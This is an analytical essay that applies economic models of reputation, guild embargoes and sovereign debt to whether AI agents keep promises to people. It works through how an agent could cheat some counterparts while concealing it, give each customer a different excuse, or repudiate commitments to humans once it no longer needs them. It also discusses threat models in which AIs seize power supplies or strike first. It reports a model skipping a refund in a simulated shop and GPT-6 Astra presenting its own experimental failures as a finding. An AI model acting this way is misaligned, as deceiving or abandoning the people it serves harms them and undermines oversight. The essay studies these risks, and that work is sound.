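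If merchants do break the embargo, about 941 of them can trade safely in the example, so the embargo lowers the ruler's revenue by only about 0.35 per period, or 3.1 in all. That is enough to deter him from cheating one merchant, if the guild is sure to notice, but not from cheating 59 at once, which saves him 5.9. With other numbers, an embargo that some merchants break might still deter him, but the guild can't rely on that.

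Efficient trade is secure in the model when the guild can punish its own members. A merchant then obeys an embargo because he fears the guild, whatever the ruler offers him. Many guilds could do this because they controlled valuable privileges at home, such as exemption from tolls and the sole right to sell certain goods in the town. A member who broke an embargo could lose these privileges. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred any such merchant from selling, lodging or eating with the others.

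### Bruges and other medieval cases

Merchants responded to promises of safety. Genoese trade with North Africa had never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1161, when Genoa and the local ruler signed a fifteen-year security agreement. It then rose to 1,057 lire, although the agreement cut the customs fee only slightly. Merchants also retaliated against rulers who went back on their word. When the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on Jewish traders around 1050, they sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he gave in after a year.

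The most informative case in Greif's chapter is Bruges, where the city's treatment of German merchants changed as they became better organized. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign traders moved their business to Aardenburg in protest at how the city treated them. After two years the city agreed to new terms. It then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif attributes this to the Germans' local association, the *Kontor*, which included only the merchants who happened to be in Bruges. It couldn't stop others from coming to trade during an embargo, so the city had little reason to fear one.

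The German towns soon acquired that power. In 1284 they embargoed Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship, and they posted vessels in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. When merchants from Bremen refused to take part, the other towns expelled them from every *Kontor*. In 1307 the Germans embargoed Bruges again, this time alone, and within two years they secured agreements that the city kept. By 1358 the towns had formed a league, the Hansa, which threatened to expel any member for good if it broke a new embargo. Bruges offered Cologne trading privileges, but Cologne refused them, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

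This fits the model well, because the same city treated the same group better once the group could act together. But it is only one city's history, and Greif interprets it with the model in mind. His account of Tabriz, in Persia, is less encouraging. Genoa banned trade with the city in 1340, after its ruler had confiscated Genoese goods, and enforced the ban so strictly that the father of a sick merchant had to explain why his son had passed through, even without merchandise. The embargo led the ruler to promise compensation and protection in 1344, and the Genoese returned. He didn't keep the promise, and attackers robbed the merchants, killed many of them and did 200,000 lire of damage.

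### The historians' objections

Dessí and Ogilvie argue in *Social Capital and Collusion* (2003) that the historical record contradicts the guild model. Most large trading centers had at least half a dozen competing foreign guilds. If a ruler mistreated one guild but stayed on good terms with the others, they had little reason to join a boycott. When the Pisans embargoed Sicily in 1137, for example, the Genoese and the Venetians went on trading there. When the Venetians boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants from smaller trading nations took up the business.

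Both accounts discuss the 1358 embargo on Bruges. Greif counts it as a success because the city gave in. The longer version of *Social Capital and Collusion* adds that smugglers weakened the embargo, and that the Flemish rulers afterwards gave extensive privileges to the merchants of Kampen and Nuremberg, who had done most to break it. Both accounts can be right, since the embargo hurt Flanders enough to bring about a settlement, and the rewards gave other towns a reason to break the next one.

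Dessí and Ogilvie also blame guilds for much of the danger merchants faced. Pisan and Genoese merchants fought each other in Messina in 1129, and a fight between their guilds in Acre a century later put traders from Ancona at risk. They offer a different reason for guilds to exist. A ruler couldn't easily tell whether trade had been good in a given year, so a tax collector could report a bad year and keep the difference. Merchants who pooled their money could pay the ruler in advance in return for a local monopoly. On this account, guilds and rulers cooperated at the expense of customers and other traders.

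Most guilds were local, and Dessí and Ogilvie take this as evidence that guilds didn't arise to solve a problem of foreign trade. Von der Fehr and Harbord reply that most merchants traded locally too, and that the model applies only to those who went abroad. The reply is reasonable, because guilds could have arisen for one purpose and later served another.

These objections are bad news for someone who deals with an AI agent. They cast doubt on a universal boycott as a remedy, but they support the claim that a ruler could mistreat one group and still trade with the rest. If some merchants usually broke embargoes, rulers were freer to do this than Greif and colleagues believed.

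Von der Fehr and Harbord are more optimistic about boycotts, arguing that a guild didn't need to punish its own members if it restricted membership and demanded compensation. In their version, the guild calls an embargo only when the ruler cheats a member, and lifts it as soon as he pays. A ruler who saved 0.1 by neglecting one merchant would owe about 0.11 in the next period, which cancels the gain. If he refused to pay, he would lose 100 per period under the embargo, so he pays at once. During the embargo, the ruler expects to settle with the guild soon and could profit by cheating any merchant who came to trade in the meantime. Merchants therefore stay away without the guild having to threaten them.

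Embargoes could drag on, though, as the one in 1280 did for two years. During a long embargo, a ruler can come to need the merchants who break it, and at Bruges the Flemish rulers rewarded them. A ruler can also cheat anyone outside the guild. Members have no reason to let everyone in, since each of them earns more if the guild stays small. If an AI agent's customers formed a similar closed association, it might protect them well but make everyone else an easier target.

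### How an AI agent could separate its counterparts

In the earlier example, the agent had 1,000 counterparts, each with a continuation value of 9. 500 of its promises had a temptation of 15 and the other 500 a temptation of 2. If the agent separates the counterparts with high-temptation promises, so that the others no longer react to how they are treated, cheating those 500 gains 7,500 and costs 4,500. The agent therefore breaks promises that it kept when the counterparts were pooled. It still keeps its promises to the other 500, because cheating them would gain only 1,000 and cost 4,500.

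The agent can still profit if many of its other counterparts learn that it broke a commitment. It comes out 3,000 ahead, and each of the 500 other counterparts is worth 9 to it, so up to 333 of them could leave in protest without erasing the gain.

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that governments often have separate reputations for different agreements. In their view, when a state breaks an agreement, others have reason to trust it less only in agreements that become burdensome for similar reasons and that the state values no more than the one it broke. They compare this with a teenager who fails to build the website you hired him for. If he has just moved to the neighborhood, you might not let him look after your house either, but if he has worked reliably for you for years, you conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thought.

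Downs and Jones take their examples mostly from diplomacy. The United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations while it paid its bills to NATO, and officials in each organization judged the country by how it treated their own organization. After Haitian security forces turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, one American policymaker lamented the blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone in Germany worried about American protection as a result, because nobody there thought the United States valued the two commitments equally. These examples illustrate the theory, but they don't measure how far trust fell after a breach.

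An AI agent could divide its clients by size, because its relationships with large clients are worth more to it. A large client who hears that the agent refuses small refunds can reason that the agent has far more to lose by cheating a large client. But if the agent cheats its largest client, every small client has reason to worry. Downs and Jones find the same asymmetry among states, where reputation protects strong partners better than weak ones, and they call it disconcerting that those who need the least protection get the most.

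The agent could also divide its customers by jurisdiction. It might pay refunds in a country where officials pursue small claims and refuse them where nobody does. Customers in the first country could know this and still feel safe, because the law that protects them hasn't changed.

Dividing customers by persona or deployment works differently. One AI model might serve a bank's customers under one name and collect rent for a landlord under another. If the rent collector wrongly keeps a tenant's deposit, the bank's customers may blame the landlord's instructions. This is segmentation only if they know the same model does both jobs; otherwise, the agent has concealed who was responsible.

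The widest division would be between humans and AIs. An agent might break its promises to people while keeping its contracts with other AIs, which would defeat Hanson's hope that AIs will respect human property rights for fear of weakening their own. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, an AI supplier that hears of this has little reason to leave if the agent clearly values the supplier's business more than it valued the humans'.

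A new agent has less scope to drop counterparts one at a time. Downs and Jones expect a new state, or one with a new kind of government, to be more careful about its commitments, because other states have no record from which to tell its strong commitments from its weak ones. People who meet a new AI agent have no such record either, and may judge it by the first breach they hear of. The agent can develop separate reputations as its record grows.

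Some promises also can't be broken to only one party. Downs and Jones note that a state that breaks an agreement to protect a shared environment harms every partner at once. Likewise, an agent that promises to keep a website running for customers who all use the same servers can't let it fail for just one of them. This protects even the least valuable customer, because the agent would have to break its promise to all the others too.

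### Breaches that people excuse

An agent can also break a promise to one group without alarming the others if everyone accepts its excuse. Grossman and Van Huyck (1988), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, treat a loan to a government as a promise that depends on circumstances, even if these are unwritten. Lenders know that a government may be unable to repay in full after a very bad year, and they charge for that risk in advance. If they expected to get nothing in one year out of ten, they would have to ask for about 1.11 for every unit lent in each of the other nine years to recover what they lent.

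Lenders excuse a government that defaults in a bad year and go on lending to it, but one that refuses to pay in a good year has repudiated its debt and loses their trust.

Suppose a strike closes a port and a shop run by an AI agent delivers a thousand parcels late. Customers who can read about the strike have no reason to think the shop dishonest, and customers served by another port have no reason to expect delays. An honest agent needs customers to excuse delays like this, because otherwise one piece of bad luck could end its business. But a dishonest agent could blame the strike for parcels it never sent. Customers can rely on the excuse only if they can check that the strike happened and that it delayed their own parcels.

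Governments work hard to influence this judgment. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how a state accused of breaking international rules first denies the charge or calls the violation an accident. It then tries to persuade people that it won't happen again, either by playing down how serious the violation was or by recommitting to the rules. They illustrate this with Sweden and Israel, both accused of violating the ban on torture. A government usually has to give everyone the same account in public. An AI agent that talks to each customer privately could give each a different excuse, which would work until the customers talked to each other.

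### What the other counterparts must believe

An agent profits from cheating counterparts one at a time only if enough of the others stay, and they will stay only if they expect better treatment than the victims got. How sure they need to be depends on how much they could lose. Suppose a counterpart gains 1 if the agent keeps its word and loses 5 if it doesn't. She should leave if she thinks the chance of a breach is greater than one in six. If she would lose 50 instead, she should leave once the chance exceeds one in 51, or about 2 percent. People who entrust a lot to an agent therefore need to be almost certain that they are in a different position from its victims.

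The agent can't give them that certainty through assurances, because it would offer the same assurances to people it meant to cheat. The Italians in Bruges had a better reason to stay while the city mistreated the Germans, because their home cities were large and well organized enough to retaliate alone. A large client with a valuable contract, or a customer whose courts would enforce her claim, has similar reason to be confident.

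These grounds can disappear. In the merchant model, the 941 who remain are safe only because nobody replaces the 59 who left. If new merchants arrived, trade would return to its peak and the ruler could again profit by cheating someone. An AI shop that attracts new customers every day could keep cheating a few of them indefinitely, and those who stayed would be no safer than before. A large client may also have as little business left to offer as a small one when its contract nears its end.

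The line between humans and AIs is uncertain for the same reason. Assadi argues that if the agent broke its promises to people because they had nothing left to offer, an AI that expected newer systems to replace it might take this as a warning.

Bystanders' conclusions also depend on why they trusted the agent. In Cole and Kehoe's model, any breach reveals that a government isn't the honest type. That matters much more to people who relied on the agent's honesty than to a client who always assumed it was calculating, and who trusts it only because his business is worth more to it than cheating him would be. Segmentation should therefore work best on counterparts with leverage and worst on those who rely on the agent's honesty.

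Finally, the agent has to hide from its intended victims that nobody else would react to a breach. If the 500 counterparts with large promises knew this, they wouldn't rely on those promises, and the agent would have nothing to gain from breaking them. It needs them to feel as safe as everyone else until it cheats them, and it needs the others to go on feeling safe afterwards. But if the others learn that the victims had felt safe too, they have reason to doubt their own confidence.

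## The case that an agent may come to need no counterpart

A supermarket can lose any one customer with little effect, but it would close if it lost them all. An AI agent may likewise be able to replace each person it deals with and still depend on people as a whole. Medieval rulers were in this position, so merchants who acted together could hold a ruler to his word. If an agent could do without everyone, people could not hold it to its commitments by acting together.

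An agent's promises can fail while it still needs people, if it would gain even slightly more by cheating them all than by keeping their cooperation.

### How little the value has to fall

The agent in the earlier example has 1,000 counterparts, each worth 1 per period, and they all leave for good if it cheats any of them. It could gain 8,500 by cheating everyone but, with *δ* = 0.9, would lose 9,000 in continuation value, so it keeps every promise.

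Suppose the agent learns to do for itself a tenth of what its counterparts do for it. The value of each relationship falls from 1 to 0.9 per period, and the total falls to 8,100. That is less than 8,500, so the agent repudiates its commitments to everyone. It keeps all 1,000 promises only if each relationship is worth more than about 0.944 per period, and below that value it keeps none.

This agent is close to cheating everyone because its counterparts have entrusted it with nearly as much as their future business is worth. If every promise had a temptation of 2, the agent would gain only 2,000 by cheating everyone, and the value of each relationship could fall to about 0.22 before it cheated. People who entrust an agent with little at a time are therefore safer as it becomes more independent.

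The shop's customers may not see the change coming. A relationship loses value to the agent whenever the agent's alternatives improve. The customers could be losing leverage over the agent even while they place the same orders at the same prices and it answers them just as politely.

### What an agent could store up

Bulow and Rogoff's government no longer needed its lenders once it had saved enough to replace their loans. An agent that wanted to depend on no one would have to replace much more than credit. It might try to accumulate money, computing power and skills, but these would reduce its dependence on others to very different degrees.

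Money would help least, because a bank balance is a promise, useful only while the bank honors it and somebody will accept it as payment. An agent with savings can do without some of its counterparts, but if it repudiated its commitments to everyone and they all stopped dealing with it, it would have nobody to buy from.

Computer chips work whether or not anyone trusts their owner, but they need electricity and repairs, and they wear out. If a tenth of an agent's remaining chips failed in each period, about 35 percent would be left after ten periods. A stockpile would give the agent time, but lasting independence would require control of power stations and chip factories. People could also respond to a breach by switching off any chips in buildings they controlled, so an agent that relied on its stockpile to break commitments safely might lose the stockpile.

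Skills last longest because once an agent has learned to do its accountant's work, it can easily copy the skill, and the accountant can't take it back. Each new skill permanently makes the people who used to supply it less valuable to the agent, though the agent still needs working machines to use it on.

### A known last day

The value of a relationship also falls as its end approaches. Suppose the agent knows that its counterparts will be useless to it after a certain date, perhaps because machines will then do all that they do. Until then each is worth 1 per period, as before. With *T* periods still to come, the 1,000 relationships together are worth

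9,000 × (1 − 0.9^*T*).

With 28 periods left, this is about 8,529, which is more than the 8,500 the agent could gain by repudiating its promises, so it keeps them. With 27 left, it is about 8,477, so the agent repudiates them all.

If promises of the same size fall due in every period, the agent cheats much earlier. Counterparts who can do this calculation will stop dealing with it when 27 periods remain, so with 28 remaining it has no future business to protect and cheats then instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, as it does whenever the last period is known, so counterparts cannot trust the agent today even if the end is a hundred periods away.

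Agents may not follow this logic so far in practice. A language model running a simulated shop has skipped a refund near the end of its run, but this is much less extreme than refusing refunds from the beginning. In Cole and Kehoe's model, cooperation can also last until shortly before the end if counterparts see even a small chance that the agent is honest.

An uncertain end weakens commitments less than a known one, because there is no last period from which to reason backwards. The uncertainty works like a lower discount factor. In this example, though, the agent gains so little from keeping its commitments rather than breaking them that it would repudiate everyone if the chance of its counterparts becoming useless exceeded about 0.6 percent per period.

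### A choice between war and trade

Whether such an end comes depends on whether people will always have something to offer. Salib, the law professor whom Filan interviewed, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people might, even if AIs become better than them at everything. They propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that AIs and humans have more to gain from trading than from fighting.

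The model begins without trade. Humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If one attacks while the other ignores it, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack, and each gets a third of what it would have had if both had ignored each other.

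Contracts also let them make a small trade in each round, such as computing time for a vaccine, that is worth 3 to each side. An attack ends the game because it leaves nobody to trade with. After 1,667 rounds, the gains from trading add up to more than 5,000.

A court can enforce each of these small contracts, but only the value of future trade can keep either side from attacking. The condition for keeping one's word therefore applies to this model too, with a temptation of 5,000 and a relationship worth 3 per round.

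Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only require more rounds. If the gain stays at 3 per round, that is true only for a very patient agent. An endless series of 3s beginning today is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. When *δ* = 0.9, the series is worth 30, so no number of rounds will bring the total to 5,000.

How patient an agent must be to keep the peace depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, an agent that values a dollar next year at about 80 cents today is just patient enough. If they trade once a year, it must value that dollar at about 99.94 cents. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become more valuable over time, which would make peace easier to sustain. But their model fixes the payoff from attacking at 5,000 whenever the attack comes, even though people who had grown rich through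 trade would be more profitable to rob.

Even with enough patience, peace isn't the only equilibrium. A side that expects an attack should attack too, since a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor granting rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for humans to dominate. Humans would lose something by giving up that advantage, so doing it would be a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

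They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today, and a 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This is good evidence that trade can restrain people who could otherwise fight. It is less informative about AIs, because neither Hindus nor Muslims could expect to stop needing the other group.

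### The tax lawyer and her accountant

Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every useful job more efficiently than people. Their case that AIs would still trade with people depends on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your time is valuable enough.

Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she comes out $200 ahead by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

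An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It could maintain its own servers better than any human technician, but it would have to control the repair robots with computing power it could otherwise use to find primes. It might do better to hire people for the repairs and give them something it could easily produce in return, such as a vaccine formula. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would miss for each hour of computing it spent on repairs, and the more it could gain by hiring people.

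However, this works only if the people the AI hires don't use up whatever it is short of. An AI that is short of advanced chips can gain by employing people, since they don't need chips to live. But they do need energy, so if energy is scarce and the AI can do the repairs with less of it than a human worker needs, hiring the worker wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve. They add that a more capable AI might remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips instead.

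In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan raised two further difficulties. The most an AI would be willing to pay might be less than a person needs to live on. Explaining a job to a human might also take the AI more effort than doing the work itself. Salib agreed that either could happen and said that economists should find out how likely they are.

### Why gains from trade may not be enough

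The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and in both cases each side keeps what it owns. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty, but she might gain more by robbing her. If Alice hires Betty every year and has a discount factor of 0.9, the arrangement is worth $2,000 to her. If Betty had $50,000 in savings that Alice could take without risk, Alice would still gain from hiring her, but an Alice who cared only about money would take the savings and do her own taxes.

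Humans own land, power stations and much else that an AI might want, so the same comparison applies to them. Salib and Goldstein recognize this and give a second reason for peace, which is that war destroys resources. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 percent on average by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

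Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of what the AI and humans have to divide. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, it would expect to end up with 76 percent of the original total, and humans would expect 4 percent. Both sides could still do better by dividing everything peacefully, but humans could keep at most 24 percent. If the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it could expect to get everything by fighting. A calculating AI would then leave humans only as much as its future trade with them was worth.

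Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for humans to destroy anything in defeat. They suggest that humans could keep war very damaging, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if humans were about to lose. This might harm an AI much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware.

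Their reply describes an AI that has no reason to hold back. An AI could prefer taking from people to trading with them well before it reached that point, if their work had become worth little to it. How powerful it would have to be depends on how much reason it still had to hold back and how much people's work was worth to it, and neither is easy to estimate.

### Growing power and the temptation to strike first

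The balance of power could also change quickly. Filan argued that AIs are easier to improve than people, since engineers can add more chips to a training run but can't add another brain to a human fetus. If AIs will one day be able to take everything, humans have a reason to strike while they can still win, and AIs have a reason to strike before humans do. He compared this to a view he attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do so today.

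Trade could make this worse. In Filan's example, he sends an AI some chips in return for treatment of a mole on his back. The AI gets the chips before he gets the treatment, and it could use them in the meantime to become better at fighting him. Trade makes humans stronger too, but whoever has to deliver first is still at risk.

Salib and Goldstein consider a slower version of the same danger. An AI that might have lost a war today could instead trade peacefully, grow rich and use its wealth to become too powerful to lose. Giving it rights would then have postponed the war and made it more destructive for humans. To prevent this, they would let an AI keep its rights only if it did not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. The threat of losing its rights would deter an AI that still profited from them, but would have little effect once the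 AI was close to needing nobody, so humans would have to enforce the rules well before then.

Salib told Filan that he should be "medium worried" about these problems. He also conceded that if both sides can foresee a date soon when trade will stop benefiting them, they should probably expect war then, and so start it now. The reasoning is the same as in the unraveling of the 1,000 promises, with war in place of repudiation. He said a date two million years away wouldn't matter, because neither side would plan around it.

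His defense was that powerful parties usually act as though trade could continue indefinitely. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. However, the United States would also have to consider how other countries would react to an invasion, so its restraint may owe as much to reputation spillover as to the value of the coffee. An AI that needed nobody would not have to consider such reactions.

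Salib thought that cooperation could survive as long as the end of profitable trade wasn't obvious to either side. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid investigating the question. Salib concluded that it was probably better to know, because people could use the law to steer towards a future in which trade lasted. Avoiding the question would also be a poor safeguard, since an AI that could plan for the end of trade could presumably make its own forecast.

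### How much AI still depends on people

For now, AI systems depend on people even for much of the work they do best. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

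An earlier round of the test shows that people are still needed to notice the models' mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that October's best models satisfied 65 percent of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

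That need can disappear one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Each change like this makes the people who used to do the work slightly less valuable, as in the example of the agent that learned to do a tenth of what its counterparts did.

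An agent can also stop needing workers but still need customers. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than twenty minutes a month. It considered 22 ideas and designed a newsletter for equipment salespeople, using public agendas from 201 local governments to find projects that would soon need equipment. The plan requires almost no work from Mollick, but it would make money only if salespeople trusted the newsletter enough to pay for it.

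AI agents also depend on others for physical work, such as building power stations and repairing servers. Robots are getting better at physical work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's robots sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. But sorting parts in a factory that people built and maintain is still far from running the supply chain AI depends on.

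Forecasters disagree about how long people will remain ahead even in office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

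These dates could be too late. Experts in the same survey forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The arrival of AGI would not by itself end profitable trade. The Forecasting Research Institute left out physical work, and an AI that was better than people at every office job might still gain by hiring them, as Alice gains by hiring Betty. The forecasts also vary widely, so nobody has a known end date to reason back from. But an agent could have reason to break its commitments before profitable trade ends, if it expects the remaining trade to be worth less than what it could take.

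### Institutions that stop needing people

Even if no AI decides to break with humans, they could lose their influence over institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve human interests partly because they need human participation. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

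In the reputation model, the institution is the agent and its citizens or customers are the counterparts. Suppose a government has promised pensions to people who once paid most of its taxes. If companies run by AI come to pay most of the taxes instead, the government can break its promise without losing much revenue. Political scientists have long argued, similarly, that states funded by oil can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

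This matters for AI agents that have no goals of their own. The agent in the online shop may refund customers only because the company behind it needs their business. If the company started selling mainly to other companies' AI systems, the customer with the missing parcel would lose her protection even though the agent hadn't changed.

A gradual loss of this kind is also harder to resist than an openly broken commitment, because there may be no single breach to respond to. A government might let pensions fall a little further behind prices each year, or a company might make its complaints process a little slower. If an agent refuses a promised refund, by contrast, the customer can point to the broken promise and warn others.

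## Whether one breach changes how people see the whole agent

When a customer warns her friends that an AI agent refused her a refund, the warning hurts the agent only if they trust it less afterwards, and for that they first have to decide what "the agent" is. She dealt with one running copy of a model, which a shop's website presented as a named assistant. Another company had trained the model, and thousands of other businesses may use it. Her friends could distrust the assistant, the shop, the model, its developer or AI in general.

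### What carries an AI's reputation

Some of these things last much longer than others. *AI Identity* (2026) separates the model, which stays the same until its developer retrains it, from the configured deployment, which is the model together with its instructions, persona and tools. Such a deployment may last only for a session or a single task. A third, lower level is the particular process running on a particular machine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which is about whether AIs have mental states and what would have them, adds the model as it takes part in one conversation, regardless of which chips run it. Something that exists for one conversation has no future business to lose, so a reputation has to attach to something that lasts longer.

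In his interview with Salib, Filan asked what would count as one AI if AIs had property rights. It could be a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the weights together with the software that lets the model act, or a new party for every conversation. He compared a poor choice to giving his whole family one bank account, from which his sister could withdraw his money. Salib doubted that there was a natural answer. He would choose whatever made the system most efficient, which depends on how easily people can track a copy and how similar the copies' goals are. Filan suggested that communication matters too, and Salib agreed that it would be bad to be bound by contracts signed by another half of yourself that you couldn't talk to.

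Reputation can deter a breach only if the loss reaches whoever can prevent the next one. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the same point about legal penalties, which don't deter an AI if they fall on a different one. The paper imagines a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved the connection.

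In the refund case, the effect depends on who or what customers blame. If they blame the assistant's name, the shop can rename it. If they blame the shop, it loses sales and has a reason to change the assistant's instructions. If they blame the model, its developer could lose business from thousands of shops, which gives the developer a reason to train the model not to cheat even when a shop wants it to. But the shop that kept the twenty dollars would then suffer only a small part of the damage.

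Blame is harder to assign in a marketplace. Salib noted that someone who shops on Amazon deals repeatedly with Amazon, but also with many independent merchants, and may never buy from the same one twice.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since any other AI might waste the A-corp's money or get it into legal trouble. Customers would therefore have a lasting name to judge, backed by assets. An owner with several A-corps could still keep a separate reputation for each group of customers.

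### Inferring one copy's conduct from another's

Unlike two employees of the same shop, who may have very different characters, two copies of a model start with the same learned dispositions. If they receive the same instructions and face the same situation, they will tend to act alike, so seeing one copy cheat is strong evidence that the other would too.

Suppose customers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has learned to cheat when it benefits from cheating. Such a model cheats in 20 percent of its dealings, while any other model cheats in 1 percent, and only when a dishonest shop tells it to. Before anyone sees a breach, a customer has a 2.9 percent chance of being cheated. After one breach, the chance that the model has learned to cheat rises to 69 percent, and a customer of a different shop that uses the same model has about a 14 percent chance of being cheated.

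Now suppose dishonest shops are common, so that even a model with no inclination to cheat does so in 10 percent of its dealings. The risk starts at 11 percent, and one breach raises it only to about 11.8 percent, because the shop's instructions are a likely explanation. Customers of other shops therefore learn almost nothing from the breach, while customers of the same shop learn much more because they face the same instructions.

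Instructions can change a model's conduct a good deal. *Where is the Mind?* describes how developers train a model to play a helpful assistant and how each deployment's instructions shape that character further. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to different sets of dispositions and help the model adopt a character that suits the context. The same model might therefore be scrupulous as a bank's assistant and harsh as a landlord's.

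A copy of an agent that has no tool for issuing refunds will fail to pay them however honest it is, so its failure is no evidence about a copy that has one. Training after the breach also makes the breach weaker evidence about the current agent, because the developer may have removed the fault or introduced a new one. Even models from one developer can behave differently, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol do when they run simulated businesses.

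A careful customer would want to know which model, version and instructions the shop used. She can rarely find out, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes identifiers for AI agents as still at an early stage, so most people will have to judge by a rougher idea of which AIs are alike.

### Experiments on judging other AIs by one

People tend to assume that AIs are very alike. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on how people react to failures by government systems. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

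On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had read about an algorithm rated the Kentucky algorithm 5.32, while those who had read about a person rated the Kentucky employee 4.84. The gap was fairly small, at 0.36 standard deviations. It was about the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people's belief that algorithms are similar to one another. In an experiment with 403 people, they told some participants that the states' algorithms had little in common because different contractors had trained them. The ratings for the second algorithm and the second person were then nearly equal, at 4.64 and 4.45. The gap also disappeared in another experiment when a human made the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

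The experiments show that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They don't measure how much trust the failures destroyed, because every participant read about a failure. The failures were also miscalculations, and someone who learns that an algorithm in Arkansas made one has learned little about whether an AI shop would withhold money it owed.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) come closer to testing a breach because they studied deliberate wrongdoing and included a comparison in which nothing went wrong. US participants read about an assistant at work, either a human or an AI. In one version, the assistant installed ordinary software. In the other, it deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which harmed its coworkers. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its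 kind were to act immorally in various ways.

The first experiment had 720 participants, who rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. The second had 684, who rated either all AIs or all humans, and it gave the assistant a name, Ezal. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Whom participants rated | After the ordinary act | After the harmful act | Change |
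|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
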